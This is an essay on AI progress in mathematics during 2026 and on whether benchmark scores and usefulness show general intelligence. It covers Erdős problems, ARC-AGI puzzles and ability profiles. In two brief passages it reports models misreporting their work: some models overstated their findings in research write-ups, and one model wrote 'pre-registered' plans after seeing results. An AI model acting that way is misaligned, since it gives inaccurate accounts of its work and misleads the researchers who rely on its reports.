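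The percentage of problems solved would be a misleading score, because Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, and because it sometimes removes problems. Epoch's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how AI solved a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian and a co-author had posed in 2019 and repeatedly failed to prove. Epoch later dropped the problem as not notable enough. That judgement may be fair, but dropping problems after AI has solved them makes progress look slower.

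Most open problems require a general proof rather than an object such as a matrix. Epoch and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős for these, using 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. With one attempt and $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable 5 solved none.

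GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems in further attempts, often with larger budgets. One was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be smaller than any given fraction of 2ⁿ.

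Requiring Lean probably lowers the scores, because a model may find a proof and then fail to translate it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems have now been solved, counting solutions found with or without AI.

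### Results from May to November 2026

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof, which nine outside mathematicians checked. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had found that a suitable square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model proved that some arrangements do. Unlike a correct answer on an ordinary benchmark, the proof was also useful for further research. A week later, other researchers used its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports.

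In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to move every point in space. It says that other polynomials can reverse such a map if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. The counterexample disproves this in three or more dimensions. A reader can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

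On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They produced a Lean version of the proof the next day, and OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

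On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone still has to check that this statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups of Lean experts declared full confidence in the proof the day after its release.

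According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. He said that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, and admitted that he didn't yet fully understand its part of the argument. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what an expert and an AI system can do together. It also shows that Claude can do mathematics beyond what its expert partner could follow at the time, but it doesn't show that Claude would have found the proof without him.

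Whether AI has invented new mathematics is harder to settle. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) described even the most impressive AI results so far as applications of known techniques. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis also used many familiar ideas. His first impression was that Alpöge and Claude's proof is completely different, but mathematicians will need months to understand it.

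### Contest scores as a forecast

In mathematics, AI improved on tests before it made progress in research. In 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of grade-school problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Two years later, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, the company's best model scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics on the SAT, an American university admissions test. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved sixteen months later.

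When Epoch AI launched the pilot version of its *FrontierMath* open problems, it cited rising test scores and wrote that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. This prediction came true within months. Others expected a much longer wait. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis was one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward, and experienced forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of 2026.

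So the scores did predict at least the direction of progress, but they were much less useful for predicting what a particular model could do. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest part of the original FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. Neither model solved any of the 68 Erdős problems under Epoch's limits, though the need to write proofs in Lean may explain part of the difference.

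### Failures and costs

Developers announce the problems their models solve but rarely list the ones they don't, as Tao complained in a 2026 lecture. Adamczewski and Bloom compare such announcements to a numerator without a denominator. In January, a database of attempts on Erdős problems showed that AI succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

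Some failures do become public. In August, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had improved a related result. The failure was accurate evidence of the model's ability at the time, but it was a poor predictor of progress over the next three months.

*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts by one internal model, which had tried about 4,000 problems. If each manuscript settled a separate problem, the model solved about 18% of the problems it tried. The rate may be lower, because OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related work. Even 9% would be remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left open, especially as most of the solutions came from a single prompt.

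Costs are easy to misread for the same reason. GPT-6 Astra's two successful attempts in Epoch's benchmark cost $218 and $247, but getting those two solutions required attempting all 68 problems, so Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems and estimated that finding them had taken about $2,000 worth of computing. That figure apparently covers only the successes. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

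Selection weakens claims about how often AI succeeds, but not the claim that it can succeed. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (August 2026) illustrates the difference with a deliberately vague prediction that some AI tools will, at some expense and with some supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields with some success rate. One announced proof is enough to confirm that. Researchers need a list of problems fixed in advance to replace any "some" with a number. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) goes further than Epoch by testing models on conjectures chosen at random, so that no expert's taste affects the selection.

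### Research without a proof checker

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a Lean proof. A model working on a problem can also discard thousands of bad arguments before anyone sees them. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle with tasks outside abstract fields like mathematics and programming, such as planning a wedding.

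Even within mathematics, these tests cover only part of the work. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that much of modern research consists of working out what the question is and developing the ideas needed to answer it. First Proof gives models the question, and Abouzaid and colleagues have not yet proposed a way to test whether a model can find a good one.

Research on AI itself offers a harder test, because an experiment can run perfectly and still show nothing of interest. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Both ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They had already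 been exposed to the human method, so their results provide little evidence about whether they could have invented it.

Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Their agents did all the engineering on two research questions that other researchers had studied but not yet published on. Those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but the failure is informative because the agents could evidently write and run the code and fell short in the part of the work that no program could check.

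These failures are hard to compare with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because they involved different models and Alpöge had helped with the proof. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which did badly on Epoch's research test, also solved none of Epoch's 68 Erdős problems. The gap between AI's abilities in mathematics and in open-ended research may therefore be smaller than the headlines suggest. Nobody has published a result on Epoch's research task from a model as strong as the one behind the Riemann proof. The newest evidence on unchecked work is still METR's borderline ratings for test design.

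## Arguing from scores and usefulness to general intelligence

Hardly anyone would call a system generally intelligent because of a single proof. The usual argument combines results from many fields:

1. AI systems match human experts on tests in many fields.
2. People find these systems useful in many fields.
3. When a person has abilities that broad, we call it general intelligence.
4. So these systems have general intelligence, or are close to it.

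The conclusion also requires that test results and satisfied users be signs of the same abilities in a machine as in a person, and that anyone who says "close to it" be able to measure how far a system still has to go.

### Proponents of the argument

Microsoft Research published the best-known early version of this argument in March 2023. Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had access to GPT-4 before its release, and in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* they called it an early and still incomplete version of AGI. They mostly avoided standard benchmarks, because the model might have seen the questions in training, and made up their own tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams. The researchers then altered the code, removed the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did in the right place.

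The altered unicorn task was harder to fake than an exam answer, because a memorised drawing wouldn't show where the altered unicorn's head was. But the researchers picked the tasks and judged many of the answers informally, and outsiders couldn't repeat the tests on the version of GPT-4 the researchers had used. Their definition of intelligence, which 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994, also includes learning from experience, and they conceded that GPT-4 couldn't update itself from experience.

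In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue without qualification that current models already have general intelligence. The four, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, define it informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes some of their evidence. In a 2025 Turing test, a text conversation in which people try to tell a machine from a human, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Models had also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped to prove theorems and solved problems from PhD exams.

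The four researchers accept that no single test is decisive. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that evidence accumulates, as it does when we judge people, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. This is their best point, because we don't make people pass exams in law, medicine and physics before we accept that they are generally intelligent.

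Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defend only the weaker conclusion that AGI is close. In September 2026 Legg said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had just done, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He gave a 50% chance that "minimal" AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, would arrive by 2028. By late November his provisional estimate for reaching it before 2028 was 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Hassabis's definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and in October he expected to see it within two to three years. Less than a year earlier he had said five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

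Both men know their company's unreleased models, so their forecasts are worth more than most. They also have reasons to sound urgent, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously. In April he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems still to solve. His forecast therefore assumes that researchers will solve them soon, and current test scores can't show whether they will.

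### Whether many tests add up to general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues against inferring general ability from results on many tests. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. He walks through rooms of odd categories, then opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues thought researchers were treating benchmarks like that museum, as if a limited collection could cover everything. ImageNet, for example, is a particular set of pictures and labels, but people cited progress on it as progress in machine vision generally.

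Their argument is stronger as one about sampling than as the general point that a finite test can't prove a claim about everything, which would count equally against every exam people take. A pollster can question 1,000 voters and estimate what millions think because the voters are drawn from a definite population. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from. Benchmark designers choose tasks they have thought of, have data for and know how to grade, so a model could do well on all of them and badly on much of what they left out.

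The usual reply is that varied evidence can support a broad claim without proving it. Bean and colleagues, who found many faults in existing benchmarks, still think that combining varied, precisely defined ones strengthens the evidence for broader claims. Freiesleben adds that combining tests should be easier with models than with people, because psychologists can rarely get the same volunteers to take dozens of tests.

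If a system fails a fraction f of all tasks, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tasks in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 1% and n at 300, that is about 5%. So 300 straight passes would be good evidence of a failure rate below 1%, even if there were billions of tasks in total. But this assumes the tasks were chosen at random. If all 300 have short written answers that a computer can check, passing them is little evidence of how the system would do on tasks that don't.

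Existing tests are closer to that second case. Leading models get nearly everything right on many written exams, but the best score on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index was 15.8% in July. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so fifty good scores are much weaker evidence than fifty independent ones would be. So AI systems match experts on tests in many fields, but the tests don't establish that they match experts in most fields.

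### The same behaviour from a person and a machine

The *Nature* comment argues that because we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand something, it would be unfair to require such a check for machines. In a reply on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a huge look-up table could contain a suitable answer for every possible conversation, and so pass any written test without having any intelligence.

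Maudlin's table would be larger than the visible universe, as he admits, and models that prove new theorems are evidently doing more than looking up answers. But his example shows that behaviour can't settle the question by itself, because we also have to consider what produced it. He compares this to buying fruit. A glance is enough to recognise a real apple in an ordinary shop, but not if you know that somebody has been making convincing fakes. We know that a person's answers come from a brain much like our own, so a few good answers justify more conclusions about a stranger's other abilities than about a model's.

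The comment also changes its standard. Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed that it defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls requiring abilities that involve a body an anthropocentric bias. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), which otherwise focuses more on problems with the question than with the answer, makes a related criticism that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a system could be intelligent in a fairly general way and still be unable to do many things that people do.

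Critics say that children learn a concept from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of data. In their comment, Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess, whose rules don't change, but an employer whose work changes every few months would much prefer the person who learns ten times as fast.

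### Chollet's objection and the ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficient skill acquisition, which makes the difference between having a skill and acquiring one central. A chess program can beat every human because its developers gave it that skill through programming and practice, and still be unable to learn a new card game.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be new to everyone who tries them and to need only very basic knowledge. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, but a tiny invented one shows how they work (B is blue, G is green, R is red and a dot is an empty cell):

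| | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | B · · | · · · | · G · | · · · | B · R |
| Middle row | · · R | · · · | · G · | · G · | · · R |
| Bottom row | · · · | B · R | R · · | R G · | · G · |

Both examples fit a rule in which coloured cells fall straight down until they hit the floor or another cell. A solver who had seen only the first example might guess that every coloured cell moves to the bottom row, but in the second, one of the green cells stops in the middle row. In the new grid, the blue cell falls to the bottom, the green one stays where it is, and the two red ones stack on the right. The answer has an empty top row, "· · R" in the middle and "B G R" at the bottom.

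The third version replaces grids with small video games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover what the buttons do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which the player must copy a small picture using a container of paint. Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth move that one button rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before using the paint. GPT-5.5 misidentified another game as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

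Scores on the games depend on how many moves the player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives the formula for a level as

score = (h/a)²

where h is the number of moves a typical successful person needed and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25% for that level, and unfinished levels score 0. Later levels count for more. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took a score of 7.8% to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten, but a model that finished every level in 3.6 times as many moves as a person would get about the same score.

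| Version | People | An early AI score | Best AI scores by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | About 20% (2020) | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | At least two people solved each task | 24% (2025 competition) | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | At least two of ten people finished each game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 81.2% with the standard scaffold, 100% with a developer's own |

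The human results for the two older versions come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The Foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles, meaning that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. In *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), ordinary people online solved an average of 64% of the first version's public evaluation puzzles.

Models have reached high scores faster on each new version of the test. The first version lasted about five years before OpenAI's o3 came close to human scores in December 2024. Models passed 90% on the second within 16 months of its release. On the third, the record was 30.2% in July, when Claude Opus 5 also scored 97.5% and 90.4% on the older versions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. By October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on the third version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal,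 2026) reports the December results, including 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard scaffold.

GPT-6 Astra's result also depends on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down between moves. The score of 99.9% came from a scaffold that also preserves the model's reasoning. OpenAI had earlier raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3% with similar settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are acceptable if any customer can use them and the evaluator reports them. The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

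### What the puzzle scores show about intelligence

High scores on ARC-AGI don't always require general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data in about four hours. It can't hold a conversation or do anything else of note. The approach worked less well on the harder puzzles in the second version, where the model scored about 17%.

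Large models may also have trained on puzzles like ARC's. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3, the model used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned the benchmark. The Foundation believes that developers' models have trained, deliberately or not, on enough similar puzzles to need much less adaptation during the test. That would be skill gained through practice, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

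The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are designed to differ from the public ones, so practice helps less, though it may still help. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but one small benchmark can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

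GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to dismiss. It needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It still sees that gap in systems that try moves by brute force, but the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. A sceptic who had relied on ARC Prize's original expectation should now think it more likely that models can adapt to unfamiliar problems.

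But the score is based only on moves made during the game. Chollet's original definition also includes everything a system experienced beforehand, and developers don't disclose how many practice games their models have played. People also arrive with years of experience, some of it with video games. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the people in the study earned less than $20 per game. This difference matters because ARC Prize defines AGI as learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

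ARC Prize doesn't consider GPT-6 Astra to be AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite way to win. Passing them shows that a model can learn a simple new world quickly, which is more than an exam shows. It doesn't show whether the model could learn a new job over several months.

### Jagged capability

People's abilities vary, but usually in ways that other people can anticipate. AI systems have jagged capability, meaning they are strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. The 2023 paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues, popularized the term. In its experiment, Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on 18 tasks than those who did not. On another task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage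 points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

By 2026, models had different weaknesses. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol could make progress on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but it scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can finish. Alberto thought that on the current trend models would saturate those games by the end of the year, and they did. So a weakness can be real evidence against generality when someone finds it, even if it disappears a few months later.

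Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the 2023 study, describes the newer kind of weakness in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and considers Fable 5.2 almost there. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control a tiny keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. It also wrote an economics paper with a clever design, comparing company registrations before and after changes in filing fees. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to register its methods in advance, but it wrote some of the plans after seeing earlier results.

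These are one enthusiastic user's impressions of tasks he picked himself. They still tell us something about premise 3, because a human researcher who could design that study would almost certainly know that nobody wants to read 182 pages. Another AI model, acting as a reviewer, twice found problems in the paper, and the revisions made the writing more convoluted. Mollick thinks the paper is close to a real contribution but can't be published as it stands. An expert could decide what to cut and what to check, but a non-expert might be unable to use the work.

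### A profile of ten abilities

One response to jaggedness is to report a profile instead of a single verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the standard map of human cognitive abilities, and gave each a tenth of the total. The published scores, in points out of ten, were:

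| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** |

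GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and later models would probably score higher, at least on reasoning and vision. The profile still shows where the 30-point gain came from. Most of it was in reasoning, mathematics, hearing, and reading and writing, while long-term memory didn't improve.

Weighting the ten abilities equally makes little difference to the total, though it is easy to criticize because few people think speed matters as much as reasoning. Doubling the weight of memory storage lowers GPT-5's total from 57% to about 52%, and leaving out speed and hearing raises it to 60%. A more serious objection is that psychologists derived the ten abilities from how people's test results vary together, and a model's abilities may be related differently, as Freiesleben concedes. A model might also have an important weakness that no human has, which a list of human abilities wouldn't include.

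How to combine the scores matters much more than the weights. Adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, so a system with zero for memory storage and full marks on everything else would get 90%. Multiplying them would give that system zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would in effect have amnesia, and that its total score could be misleading.

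Whether one very low score should rule out general intelligence depends on what the term means. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He still had an above-average IQ, could hold a conversation and solved crosswords, and nobody concluded that he had lost his general intelligence. But he couldn't live independently or learn a new profession. If "general intelligence" means being able to reason about many things, a zero for memory shouldn't rule it out. A zero should rule it out under the definition in the *Nature* comment, being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, because so many of those tasks depend on remembering what happened last week.

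Software can make up for some of this. A scaffold can save notes and return them to the model later, much as Molaison might have used a diary, and better record-keeping clearly helped GPT-6 Astra with ARC's games. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds mask a missing ability. That seems too strict if the whole system, including its notes, does the job as well as a person. The better test is whether the system improves with practice, and when Epoch AI had models play the same board game repeatedly, they learned little, if anything.

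### Usefulness and the economic criterion

Usefulness is weaker evidence of general intelligence than test scores are. Electricity is useful in almost every field but has no intelligence. A tool can be useful in many fields because people in each one have found a way to use it, in which case much of the generality comes from the people.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had objected to GPT-4's exam results, developed a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on speed, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis,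 a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in a hospital it missed two thirds of cases.

On this view, it matters little whether a model counts as AGI, because no threshold of capability would bring sudden effects. The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute this view, since Narayanan and Kapoor were making a claim about how quickly AI changes the economy. They would expect the bottleneck in code review that Chen and Stratton found. A system that could learn a job as a new employee does would challenge this view more, because it would remove much of the need to reorganise.

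Others think economic usefulness is the only criterion worth having. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025 that declaring AGI based on some milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark would be an economy growing at 10% a year. The best argument for this view is that the economy is much harder to game than a benchmark. Customers pay for whole jobs, including the parts no test designer thought of, and a weakness that spoils the work soon costs somebody money.

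Defining AGI by economic impact has odd consequences, though. If one country banned a model and another used it everywhere, the model would be AGI only in the second. It makes more sense to ask what work a system could do if employers let it, but answering that requires tests again. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra showed why this is difficult. The company highlighted the model's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but gave no result for GDPval, its own test of paid work, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out. Because ARC-AGI-3 tests puzzle-solving, the score can't show whether the model meets the economic definition.

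### Chosen tests and moving goalposts

Sceptics accuse enthusiasts of choosing the tests, and a good deal of evidence supports the charge. Developers decide which scores to publish, and most of the benchmarks they highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one company's announcements. They also spend most on training for tasks that a computer can check, and the same tasks make convenient benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in the spring that models could automate a field only if they had enough knowledge of it and an exact way to verify answers. Expert-level results from such fields could accumulate indefinitely without showing much about other fields.

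The enthusiasts' best answer is that many of the results now come from tests they didn't choose. Chollet built ARC-AGI to expose what language models couldn't do. Mathematicians picked the First Proof problems from their own unpublished research, and Erdős posed his questions long before language models existed. The objection was fair for GPT-4's bar exam result but is much less convincing for these tests. It is still convincing for long, messy work, where the best models still score low on independent tests such as GDPx.

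Enthusiasts accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. People once treated chess, conversation and olympiad mathematics as signs of real intelligence, and stopped when machines succeeded at them. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* objects to hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", because no evidence could refute them. That objection would be fair against anyone who says after every result that the next one will be decisive.

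Sometimes, however, the original test was a poor measure of general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. It was reasonable to conclude that chess requires less than Hofstadter had thought. The Turing test has a similar problem, because it seems to measure impersonation at least as much as intelligence. In the 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, which used five-minute conversations, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to act like a particular kind of young person, but only 36% of the time without that instruction.

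A sceptic who revises a test can avoid the charge of moving the goalposts by giving a reason that doesn't depend on AI having passed it, and by saying in advance what would be enough. Chollet has done fairly well on both counts. ARC Prize said when it launched the third version of its test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and Chollet had written in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This standard lets him keep producing new tests, but it also gives enthusiasts a way to be proved right. Their case gets stronger if AI beats each new version sooner than the last, although a few puzzle formats are a small part of what people find easy.

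The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may not fit that standard. Faisal reports that it is planned for early 2027 and will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people can do the tasks and models can't, that will be a new and important gap. If most people fail them too, a low score will be evidence that a model lacks AGI in Hassabis's sense, which includes the creativity of the greatest scientists, but not that it lacks AGI in Legg's minimal sense.
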